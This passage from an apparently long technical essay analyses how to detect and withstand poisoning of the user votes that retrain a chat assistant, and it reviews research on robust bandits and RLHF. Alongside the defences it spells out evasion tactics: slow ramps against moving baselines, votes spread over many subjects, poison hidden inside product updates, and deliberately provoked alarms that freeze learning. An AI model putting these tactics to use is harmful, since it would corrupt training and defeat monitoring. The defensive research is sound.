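2. The detector averages the reconstruction errors over the batch. A larger error suggests that the new items differ from those it has learned.
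3. It fits a straight line to the recent errors to find their trend.
4. It tests whether the earlier trend helps to predict the later one. If not, it reports drift.

Two additions are meant to stop attackers from distorting what the network learns. The first reduces the influence of items whose errors are far from the others in the batch. The second adds a model of random noise to the network and switches off inputs that seem corrupted. The design has no check for periodic attacks, so the protection depends mainly on false data being rare or unusual.

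Korycki and Krawczyk compared their detector with five existing ones on 12 data streams, six of them artificial. Each detector triggered retraining of the same type of classifier. In one set of tests, they changed the labels of 5% to 25% of items at random. In another, they inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 artificial items, each group forming a coherent false pattern. Even 100 groups make up only about 2.5% of the shortest stream.

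The new detector ranked first on every stream in both tests, and again when only 5% to 30% of items had labels. With heavy poisoning, the classifiers paired with the other detectors often did no better than guessing. Removing each protection in turn showed that reducing the influence of outlying items helped more against scattered false labels, while the noise model helped more against coherent patterns.

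### Problems with the robustness measure

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. Korycki and Krawczyk introduced a measure called Relative Loss of Robustness. If M₀ is a classifier's accuracy on clean data and Mₗ its accuracy at poisoning level l, then:

RLRₗ = (M₀ − Mₗ) / M₀

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the relative loss is 0.25, so lower values should be better. But in the published tables, higher values are ranked as better. Against coherent patterns, the new detector scored between 0.60 and 0.90, and the best rival on each stream scored between 0.26 and 0.74. If the scores are losses, the new detector lost the most accuracy, which contradicts the paper's graphs and conclusions.

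The tables may show the accuracy that remained instead of the accuracy lost. Their values also don't fit the formula for combining poisoning levels, which cannot give a result above 0.2 with five equally weighted levels. The rankings are therefore more reliable than the scores.

Classifier accuracy is also an indirect test of whether a detector can identify the cause of a change. The detector never labels a change as an attack. It is designed to report valid drift and ignore other changes, and the study does not measure how often it does each correctly.

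### When false votes are common or drift is rare

The tests covered false labels in up to 25% of a stream, but an attacker can concentrate false votes in time. In the earlier example of an assistant that retrained every five hours, 250 false votes made up about 30% of one batch. If false votes became the majority, the protections might treat the honest votes as outliers and suppress them instead.

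A patient attacker can also satisfy Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that valid drift becomes more common as the stream progresses. In the earlier attack on a moving baseline, false votes grew from 200 a week to 5,000, when they made up 20% of the total. Korycki and Krawczyk did not test attacks that grow in this way.

Honest drift can violate the assumption too. If 5% of users are lawyers who come to want more cautious answers, their votes may always look like a small, unusual minority. Even a change that eventually reaches everyone starts with a few people, so a filter that suppresses minority votes will delay adaptation to it.

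### Requiring several cohorts to agree

The developer can also run one detector per cohort and treat a change as widespread only if several detectors raise an alarm. An attacker may control some cohorts, so the developer has to decide how many alarms to require.

*Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2015) studies this problem for networks of sensors. A faulty, or "Byzantine", sensor may behave in any way, including sending invented readings or staying silent to prevent an alarm. The other sensors all observe the same change.

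If the system adds every sensor's readings into one CUSUM, a single dishonest sensor can make the sum climb when nothing has changed. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but each tenfold reduction makes real changes take roughly ten times as long to detect, whereas with honest sensors it would add only a fixed amount to the delay.

Bayraktar and Lai run a separate CUSUM for each sensor and wait for the second alarm. If at most one sensor is dishonest, at least one of the two alarms comes from an honest sensor. To tolerate up to c dishonest sensors, the system waits for c + 1 alarms. It also needs at least c + 1 honest sensors, or the dishonest ones could keep the count from reaching c + 1 by staying silent. The rule therefore works only if fewer than half of the sensors are dishonest.

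With ten cohorts, the assistant's developer could tolerate four compromised ones by requiring alarms from five. Tolerating more compromised cohorts slows detection, as these estimates for a rise from 70% to 75% show. The estimates assume equal cohorts, independent votes and a false-alarm interval of 50 weeks, whatever the compromised cohorts do.

| Arrangement | Compromised cohorts tolerated | Average delay |
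|---|---|---|
| One CUSUM for all votes | 0 | 11 hours |
| Three large cohorts, two must agree | 1 | 1.6 days |
| Ten cohorts, five must agree | 4 | 5 days |

Bayraktar and Lai also recommend dividing the sensors into three large groups when only one sensor may be dishonest, because each group collects evidence faster. With nine sensors, this grouping reduces their bound on how quickly the detection delay grows as false alarms become rarer to a third of the bound for separate sensors.

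The guarantee depends on the choice of cohorts. If the developer assigns accounts to cohorts at random, the attacker's accounts will fall into all of them and every cohort will trigger an alarm. Cohorts need to differ in something hard to fake, such as payment history or years of ordinary use. Each of the ten cohorts casts 2,000 votes a week, so an attacker needs about 400 false up-votes a week to raise one cohort's up-vote share from 70% to 75%. To trigger five alarms, the attacker needs about 2,000 false votes a week and accounts in five different cohorts.

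Agreement among user cohorts is also weaker evidence than agreement among sensors. Bayraktar and Lai assume that sensors independently measure one event, but a faulty update can make every cohort unhappy without changing anyone's preferences. Disagreement among cohorts doesn't prove an attack either, since honest drift can be limited to some of them.

The developer can at least find out which cohorts changed. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) does this by comparing every permitted combination of changed streams and choosing the one that best fits the data. In one simulation with a single changed stream, the method collected ten more observations after the alarm and identified the correct stream. If one or two of ten cohorts have changed, there are 55 combinations to compare.

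### Combining the signs

Timing and breadth both provide evidence about the cause of an alarm, and Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine them. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose every alarm comes from either an attack or drift, and 10% come from attacks. The change begins suddenly in 80% of attacks and 30% of cases of drift. It is concentrated in new accounts in 70% of attacks and 10% of cases of drift. If the two signs are independent within each group, 1,000 alarms would divide as follows:

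| | Attack | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 100 | 900 |
| Sudden | 80 | 270 |
| Sudden and concentrated in new accounts | 56 | 27 |

Of the 83 alarms with both signs, 56 are attacks, so the probability of an attack is about 67%. The same calculation in odds is:

(10 / 90) × (80 / 30) × (70 / 10) = 2.07

The second and third factors are likelihood ratios, which measure how much more common each sign is in attacks than in drift. A sudden start multiplies the odds of an attack by 2.7, while concentration in new accounts multiplies them by 7. With these numbers, a sudden start alone raises the probability from 10% to only 23%, and concentration alone to 44%.

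The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If they caused only 1% of alarms, the probability of an attack when both signs are present would be 16%.

### Why the 67% may be wrong

The two signs may not be independent. A launch in a new country can start suddenly and bring in many new accounts, so drift may show both signs more often than the 3% that independence implies. Suppose 8% of drift alarms have both, while each sign is still as common overall. There would then be 72 such alarms instead of 27, and the probability of an attack would fall to 44%. The developer should estimate how often the signs occur together, so as not to count the same evidence twice.

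Those estimates need more confirmed cases than most developers have. If a team has investigated 20 alarms and found two attacks, it cannot know whether 80% of attacks start suddenly. Past cases may also overstate that share, because detectors find bursts more easily than slow attacks. If the true figure were 50% rather than 80%, the probability in the example would be 56%.

Attackers can weaken both signs by starting slowly and using old or stolen accounts. If a sign becomes as common in attacks as in drift, its ratio falls to 1 and it provides no evidence. Until the developer updates the ratios, the absence of these signs would still count as evidence against an attack. The developer would calculate only a 1% probability of attack for an alarm with a slow start and no concentration in new accounts. This is a serious weakness if the developer investigates only the most suspicious alarms.

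### What a trusted panel adds

A trusted panel is a small group of verified people whom the developer asks the same questions repeatedly. It provides evidence that an attacker cannot change by voting in the product. The panel can judge a stored set of answers, which stays the same, and a sample of the assistant's current answers. If approval in the feedback stream has risen by six points, the results might point to these causes:

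| Panel's approval of stored answers | Panel's approval of current answers | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Preference drift |
| Unchanged | Higher | Product change |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Different users or tasks, or false votes |

The size of the panel determines which changes it can confirm. Suppose each member judges one answer per wave, or round of questions, and the developer compares two waves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of reporting one that did not happen, each wave needs about this many people:

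n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 70% to 76%, n is about 850. For a rise from 70% to 71%, it is about 32,600, more than the number of votes the assistant receives in a week. In the earlier calculation, the most damaging shift against a fixed baseline was only 0.15 points, and confirming it would take almost 1.5 million people.

The formula treats the two waves as independent. Asking the same people both times reduces the number needed, because some of the differences between people cancel out. If the correlation between a person's answers in the two waves is 0.3, the panel needs about 600 people for the six-point change and 22,900 for the one-point change, so small changes are still impractical to confirm.

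### Using timing to decide when to ask

A panel is too expensive to consult about every movement in the votes, but a developer can use a change-point detector to decide when to consult one. In the Bayesian example, the probability of an attack was 67%. Suppose the developer then asks a panel of 850 people about the stored answers. The panel would find no change 20% of the time if the six-point rise came from drift that affected everyone, and 95% of the time if it came from an attack. Finding no change would therefore raise the probability of an attack to 91%, while finding a clear rise would lower it to 11%.

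A developer who knows which subject the change affected can use a smaller panel. In an earlier example, 60 false up-votes raised approval on one subject from 70% to 81%. About 240 people could confirm or rule out a change that large if the developer asked them only about that subject. If the suspicious votes favour a factual claim, checking whether the claim is true may be easier than running a panel.

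Slow poisoning may not trigger an alarm promptly, so the developer also needs to survey the panel at regular intervals and should compare each wave with the first as well as the previous one. An attack that adds 0.3 points a week raises approval in the feedback stream by only 1.2 points in four weeks, far too little for a panel of 850 people to confirm. After 20 weeks, the rise is six points, and the panel has a good chance of showing whether users' preferences have changed by as much.

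### Panels that differ from users

A panel can give the wrong answer if it leaves out part of the user population. Suppose users in one country cast 20% of the votes and their approval rises from 50% to 80% because they have come to like a more direct style. Overall approval would then rise by six points. A panel with nobody from that country would show no change, and the developer might conclude that honest votes were false.

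Weighting can correct for a group that is underrepresented in the panel, but not for one that is missing. If people who cast 20% of the votes make up 5% of the panel, each of their answers has to count four times, so the result depends heavily on a few people. A panel of 850 would then provide about as much information as 580 people chosen in the right proportions, and the developer would need about 1,250 people to match a panel of 850 with the right proportions.

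Even a panel that matches all users may differ from the people who vote. Panel members answer because the developer asks them, while most users of a chat assistant never vote. Approval might be 60% in the panel and 70% in the vote stream without anything being wrong, so the developer should compare changes in approval rather than its level. A sincere campaign can also move the votes without moving the panel. The panel would show that most users do not share the campaigners' view, but the developer would still have to find out whether the campaigners were sincere.

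## Testing the monitor and acting on its alarms

A panel can take days to answer, and an assistant that retrains every five hours will train on many batches of votes before then. So the developer has to decide in advance what to do while the cause of an alarm is unknown. That decision depends on how quickly the monitor reacts and how often it is wrong, both of which the developer can measure beforehand.

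### Replaying a recorded stream

The test adds simulated changes to real feedback:

1. Take a long recording, such as 50 weeks of votes, with the time, account, subject and model version of each vote. Keep the votes in their original order, because shuffling breaks up the clusters that cause many false alarms.
2. Replay the recording unchanged, showing the monitor each vote only when it originally arrived. Adjust the thresholds until all the monitors under comparison have the same false-alarm interval.
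3. Simulate drift by altering recorded votes, for example by turning 900 down-votes into up-votes.
4. Simulate an attack of the same size by adding votes. With approval at 70%, 3,000 false up-votes contain 900 more up-votes than 3,000 honest votes would.
5. Repeat both at different speeds and breadths, keeping the totals fixed. The 3,000 votes could arrive in a day or a year, cover one subject or 200, and come from 30 accounts or 3,000.
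6. Start each simulation at many random points in the recording. Record the detection delay, the false alarms and the attacker's influence, measured as the number of false votes that arrive before the alarm.

An alarm during simulated drift is correct, but discarding the honest votes that caused it would be a mistake, so the test should count those votes separately.

A monitor with a false-alarm interval of 50 weeks should produce only about one false alarm in a 50-week recording, which is too few to measure the interval. The developer can build longer streams by drawing whole weeks at random from the recording. This preserves the clusters within each week but loses any link between one week and the next.

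The recording may also contain real attacks, which the monitor would then treat as normal. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes an attack that is hardly detectable without prior knowledge of the problem, because the distribution of false rewards doesn't change over time. A replay also can't show how users would have voted if the false votes had changed the model's answers.

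### Why sudden attacks flatter a monitor

The table shows how a CUSUM tuned to detect a rise from 70% to 71% would respond to 3,000 false up-votes on four schedules. The results assume independent votes, a fixed baseline and one false alarm per million votes.

| Length of attack | Approval during attack | Average time to alarm or end of attack | False votes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 85.4% | 3 hours | 390 |
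| One week | 73.9% | 1 day | 430 |
| Ten weeks | 70.4% | 3.7 weeks | 1,100 |
| 50 weeks | 70.1% | 22 weeks | 1,330 |

If the developer blocks each attack as soon as the alarm sounds, the monitor stops about 86% of the false votes across the two fastest attacks, but only 63% in the ten-week attack and 56% in the 50-week attack. A test with only the two fastest attacks would therefore overstate how well the monitor handles slower ones.

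A monitor with a moving baseline can look even better in a test of sudden attacks. The rule that compares each week's approval with the previous week's, using a limit of 1.37 points, would almost always catch the one-week attack, which raises approval by 3.9 points. But it would miss about 97% of the ten-week attacks, because approval rises by only 0.4 points in the first week and then stays level.

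An average delay doesn't show how long the slowest detections take. The ten-week attack sets off an alarm after less than four weeks on average, but about 6% of such attacks would finish without one. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, instead measure latency, the delay that a detector exceeds only with a chosen small probability.

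The breadth of an attack matters as much as its speed. If all 3,000 votes in the ten-week attack concern one subject, that subject's approval rises to 92.5%, and a separate CUSUM for it, tuned to 75%, would raise an alarm after about three days and 130 false votes. If the attacker spreads the 3,000 votes over 200 subjects, each gets only 1.5 false votes a week, and monitoring subjects separately is almost useless.

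The number of false votes is also an imperfect measure of harm. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) tested algorithms that learn which items to recommend, using artificial data and film ratings. Most of the algorithms did worse when the corrupted rounds were concentrated at the start of learning than when the same number were spread over time. A thorough test would therefore train a model on the votes that get through and check how its answers change.

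### Responses while the cause is unknown

| Response | Cost if the change was genuine | Saving if it was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hold new feedback for a set time | The model gives outdated answers for longer | Keeps out the false votes that are still waiting |
| Cap how far one update can move the model | Adapting takes more updates | Limits the effect of a burst |
| Give suspect cohorts less weight | The model learns less from those users | Removes much of the influence of attackers in those cohorts |
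| Roll back to an earlier version | The model loses what it has learned since | Removes the effect of false votes after that date |
| Continue as normal | None | None, and the attacker's influence grows |

A cap on the change per update works best against attackers who act quickly. If each update can make at most a fortieth of the change that the votes call for, a genuine change takes at least 40 updates, or just over eight days at five hours per update. A burst of votes within one batch achieves at most a fortieth of what the attacker wants, but an attacker who spreads the votes over 40 batches may still get the full change. A second cap, on total change over ten weeks, would slow that attacker, but it would also slow a genuine change of the same size.

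Reducing a cohort's weight is more selective. In the earlier example where an attacker cast 5,000 up-votes from new accounts, overall approval rose from 70% to 76%. Counting each vote from a new account as a fifth of a vote would lower approval to 71.5%. If the votes had come from real newcomers after a launch, the developer would be ignoring most of what they wanted. The weighting would also hardly help if the attacker had used a normal mix of old and new accounts.

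Some algorithms weight individual votes automatically. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) describes one that gives less weight to comparisons that appear unreliable. One common method, uncertainty weighting, reduces the weight of votes on subjects where the learner has little data, because a false vote has more influence there. This also reduces the weight of honest votes on new subjects.

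Rolling back the model works only if the developer goes back far enough. In the ten-week attack, the alarm comes after 3.7 weeks on average, so returning to last week's model would leave the effect of about 800 false votes in place. Going back four weeks would remove that effect, but would also discard what the model learned from about 80,000 honest votes. The developer could retrain on the honest votes if they can identify them. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025), which studies how to remove the effects of corrupted data from trained models, points out that even retraining from scratch doesn't remove the effects of corrupted data that nobody has found.

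Every hold needs an end date, because an agent with outdated preferences can be "confidently wrong", as Liang and colleagues put it, and a hold blocks the feedback that would correct it.

### A one-week hold and training every five hours

A developer can hold votes only after an alarm, or make every vote wait before the model trains on it. The first option causes no delay when there are no alarms, but it can't keep out votes the model has already trained on. The table compares training every five hours, as Cursor does, with holding every vote for a week.

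| Event | Training every five hours | Every vote waits a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 false votes over one week | About 430 reach training before the alarm | None, if the developer finds the cause within six days |
| 3,000 false votes over ten weeks | About 1,100 | About 800 |
| Sudden genuine change that cuts approval from 70% to 60% | About 60 extra down-votes before the first update | About 2,000 |

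The hold therefore keeps out up to 430 false votes in the fast attack, but leads to about 1,940 extra down-votes when the change is genuine. If there are nine sudden genuine changes for every fast attack, the hold leads to about 17,500 extra down-votes per attack prevented, or about 40 per false vote kept out. That could be worthwhile if the attacker is planting dangerous medical advice, but probably not if the false votes only make the assistant more talkative. Most dissatisfied users never vote, so the hold does more harm than the down-votes indicate.

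The standing hold also removes the main advantage of fast training. By the time the model trained on a vote, about 33 newer versions could have replaced the one the user judged. A developer who wants a week to inspect votes might do better to train once a week.

Oh's analysis puts delay and false feedback in the same formula. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total loss from learning over T comparisons grows no faster than:

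d(√T + C + D)

Here d is the number of features that describe an answer, C is the number of false comparisons, and D measures delay. When delays are random, D is their average length. Over a million votes, √T is 1,000 and the attack adds 3,000, but a one-week hold delays each vote until 20,000 more have arrived. These numbers are rough because the formula leaves out constant factors and gives only an upper limit, but they suggest that a long hold can do more harm than the attack it prevents. Oh also warns that delay leaves the learner with less data, which gives each remaining vote more influence. A developer who held back suspect votes and kept training on the rest would have this problem.

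### Provoking alarms to stop learning

If an alarm automatically freezes learning, an attacker can stop the assistant from improving without planting anything in the training data. In a CUSUM tuned to detect a fall in the share of up-votes from 70% to 65%, with a threshold of 8.69, each down-vote adds 0.154 to the sum. About 60 false down-votes within an hour would usually trigger the alarm, even though honest votes tend to pull the sum down. If each alarm froze learning for a week, an attacker could stop it indefinitely with about 60 votes a week, or 0.3% of the feedback.

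*Piecewise-Stationary Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandit with Application to Joint Communications and Sensing* (2023) shows why provoked alarms are costly for algorithms that start learning again after each one. Its limit on total loss over T steps grows as:

(G + F) · log(T / (G + F)) + G · D

G is the number of real changes, F the expected number of false alarms, and D the average detection delay. Each false alarm counts as much as a real change in the first term, because the algorithm has to relearn what it had already learned. With four real changes in a million votes, provoking 50 more false alarms would make the first term about 11 times as large. The paper's limit on F assumes that false alarms happen by chance, so it doesn't apply when someone causes them deliberately.

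The developer can make this attack harder by averaging each account's votes before running the detector, so that 60 votes from one account count as one opinion. A freeze could also cover only the affected subject or cohort, and end after a fixed time unless the developer finds evidence of an attack. But an attacker who knows when learning will resume can wait, so the developer should check the held votes before using them.

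### Hiding poison inside a real change

An attacker can also wait for a change the developer expects. Suppose a product update raises approval from 70% to 74%. An attacker who adds 800 up-votes a week from release day raises it to 75%. The alarm sounds, but the developer attributes the whole rise to the update and resets the baseline to 75%. The monitor then treats 800 false votes a week as normal, and after ten weeks the model has trained on 8,000 of them.

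An A/B test before release would help only if it were large. With 5,000 votes on the new version, the test's estimate of 74% approval would typically be off by 0.6 points, so approval one point above that estimate on release day would not be clear evidence of an attack. Before resetting the baseline, the developer could check whether approval has also risen among users kept on an old version. An attacker who votes only on answers from the new version could avoid this check, but would have to know which version wrote each answer.

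### Learners that start again after a change

Learning theorists study a simpler version of the developer's problem, called the multi-armed bandit. At each step, a learner chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees a reward for that option only. For the assistant, the options could be styles of answer and the reward an up-vote. Regret measures how much expected reward the learner loses by not always choosing the best option:

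regret = Σ (expected reward of the best option at time t − expected reward of the chosen option)

When the best option can change, old rewards may mislead the learner. In *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017) ran CUSUM or Page-Hinkley alongside a standard bandit algorithm and restarted the algorithm's estimates after each alarm. This reduced regret on Yahoo! data about which web pages people clicked.

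*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) explains that a learner is slow to notice when a previously poor option improves, because it rarely chooses that option. Similarly, if users come to like a style the assistant hardly ever uses, few votes will reflect the change, and the monitor can miss it.

A learner can also restart on a schedule, without having to detect a change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* that periodic restarts give the same regret guarantee as more complicated methods that gradually discount old data. An attacker cannot provoke a scheduled restart, but the learner regularly discards good data.

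*Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) improves the guarantee for restarts by treating drift between two restarts as a small error in a fixed model. An error of at most ε per step adds a loss of order nε over n steps. Other researchers treat false feedback similarly, as a limited amount of error that the learner has to withstand.

### Learners that withstand some false feedback

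In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme let an adversary change rewards by a total of at most C, and their learner's performance declines gradually as C grows. For reinforcement learners that don't know C, earlier bounds on regret grew faster with C than necessary. Wei, Dann and Zimmert proved a tighter bound in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their method runs several algorithms, each designed for a different amount of corruption, because an algorithm designed for more corruption is safer but learns less efficiently.

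Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, Wei and colleagues' regret bound grows as √T + C. They compare it with earlier bounds, including √T + C^(1/3)T^(2/3) from work on changing environments. For a million votes (T) and 3,000 units of corruption (C), the first expression gives 4,000 and the second about 145,000. An algorithm designed for arbitrary change can therefore have a much weaker guarantee against a limited attack.

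The better guarantee is limited because it measures success against the original, uncorrupted rewards. If real approval of one style rises by five percentage points and stays there for a million votes, the total difference is 50,000, far more than the 3,000 false votes. A learner that counts all differences as corruption would need a large allowance C to cover honest drift, and an attacker could use the same allowance.

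Setting C too low is risky. In experiments reported in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024), regret grew steadily with corruption when the learner was given C, but rose rapidly past a certain level of corruption when it wasn't.

Many guarantees also assume that the adversary acts before seeing the learner's choice, but a user reads an answer before voting on it. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who sees the choice first and proves that this problem is fundamentally harder. When the learner knows C, one of the paper's guarantees includes a loss proportional to KC, where K is the number of options.

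### Forgetting old data and resisting new data

A learner that forgets quickly can follow drift, but it has less honest data to outweigh false votes. Yang, Liu and Lai (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits with Non-stationary Rewards*, studied drift and attacks together, using a learner that restarts regularly and a simulated attacker who wants it to choose the worst of five options. When the learner chooses that option, the attacker keeps the reward from falling below a minimum that shrinks over time. The attacker changes the reward for any other choice to zero.

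The learner chose the target in less than 0.5% of 10 million steps without an attack, but 89.5% of the time when an attacker knew the restart schedule. A second version, which didn't need the schedule, reached 97.9%, but the attacker had to change the rewards about four times as much in total. Someone with ordinary accounts could not copy this attack exactly, because it requires intercepting and replacing honest feedback.

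The researchers then designed a learner that raises its reward estimates to encourage exploration, so that a few falsified low rewards do not make it abandon a good option. Its regret is at most of order:

VΔ + T/√Δ + Φ(T/Δ) log Δ + Φ

V is the total amount by which honest rewards drift, Δ is the number of steps between restarts, and Φ is the attacker's budget. The table shows the first three terms for a million votes, with V = 0.5 and Φ = 3,000.

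| Time between restarts | Drift: VΔ | Learning: T/√Δ | Attack: Φ(T/Δ) log Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 10,000 | 7,100 | 1,490,000 |
| Ten weeks | 100,000 | 2,200 | 183,000 |
| 50 weeks | 500,000 | 1,000 | 41,000 |

Longer intervals make the drift term larger and the attack term smaller. With weekly restarts, the attack term exceeds the number of votes, so the guarantee is useless. The guarantee is probably pessimistic, because it multiplies the attacker's whole budget by the number of restarts, although the attacker can spend the budget only once. Still, a developer can't choose the best interval without estimating both the drift and the attacker's budget.

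*ANML* (2026) reports a small experiment on this conflict. It combined 30% adversarial data with labels that became outdated over five periods, and gave older examples exponentially less weight. At a moderate rate of label drift, this weighting reduced the error from 14.4% to 12.6%. At higher rates, the outdated and adversarial labels together overwhelmed every method. When the examples' measured features drifted instead of their labels, the same weighting increased the error by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points.

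### An attack on learning from human comparisons

Lifeng Lai's group at the University of California, Davis, also studied online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people keep comparing a model's behaviour while it learns. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (2025), Yang, Lyu and colleagues attacked a learner that has people compare each unfamiliar behaviour with a fixed reference m times, then estimates a reward from the share of favourable answers.

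The attacker intercepts the answers, leaving those about the target behaviour unchanged and altering the others to make every alternative look worthless. In a simulated 11-by-11 grid, the attack taught the learner to move down, which had an average reward of 0.2, when it should have moved right, which averaged 0.8. The number of behaviours the attacker had to interfere with grew more slowly than the total, because a learner that already prefers the target seldom tries anything else.

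The proposed defence assumes that the attacker can change at most C of the m answers about any behaviour. If ō is the share of favourable answers, the learner replaces it with:

ō + γ(1 − ō), where γ = C / (C + m)

For example, if an attacker can change 10 of 100 answers and lowers the share from 70% to 60%, the learner raises it to 63.6%. The correction increases low shares the most, which makes the learner more likely to keep trying behaviours that an attacker may have made look bad. The correction keeps behaviours in the same order, so it can't by itself restore a ranking that the attacker has already changed.

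In the defended simulation, the learner chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same rate as an ordinary learner that was not attacked. This is weak evidence that the correction works, because an ordinary learner would probably have withstood the attack too. The stated settings imply about 8 trillion comparisons per behaviour, and the attacker could change fewer than one in a million of them. Yang, Lyu and colleagues do not report testing an ordinary learner against the same limited attack. The defence also requires the developer to know C, and the true rewards never change.

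*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) relaxes some of these conditions. It limits the total number of flipped answers, C, instead of the number per behaviour, and asks for only one comparison per episode. Its learner aims to improve the average result in the worst share α of cases. Over K episodes, the learner's regret has an ordinary learning term proportional to √(K/α) and a corruption term proportional to C/α. Focusing on the worst 10% of cases therefore multiplies the learning term by about 3 and the corruption term by 10. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the robust learner consistently had lower regret with uncertainty weighting than without it.

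*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes methods for training on a stored set of comparisons that withstand a limited number of deliberately flipped labels. Earlier defences for such training dealt mainly with random errors. A developer who pools months of votes before training is closer to this setting than to Lai's online one. In either setting, the developer cannot tell from a limit on the number of false labels whether an unexpected label is false or a user has changed their mind.
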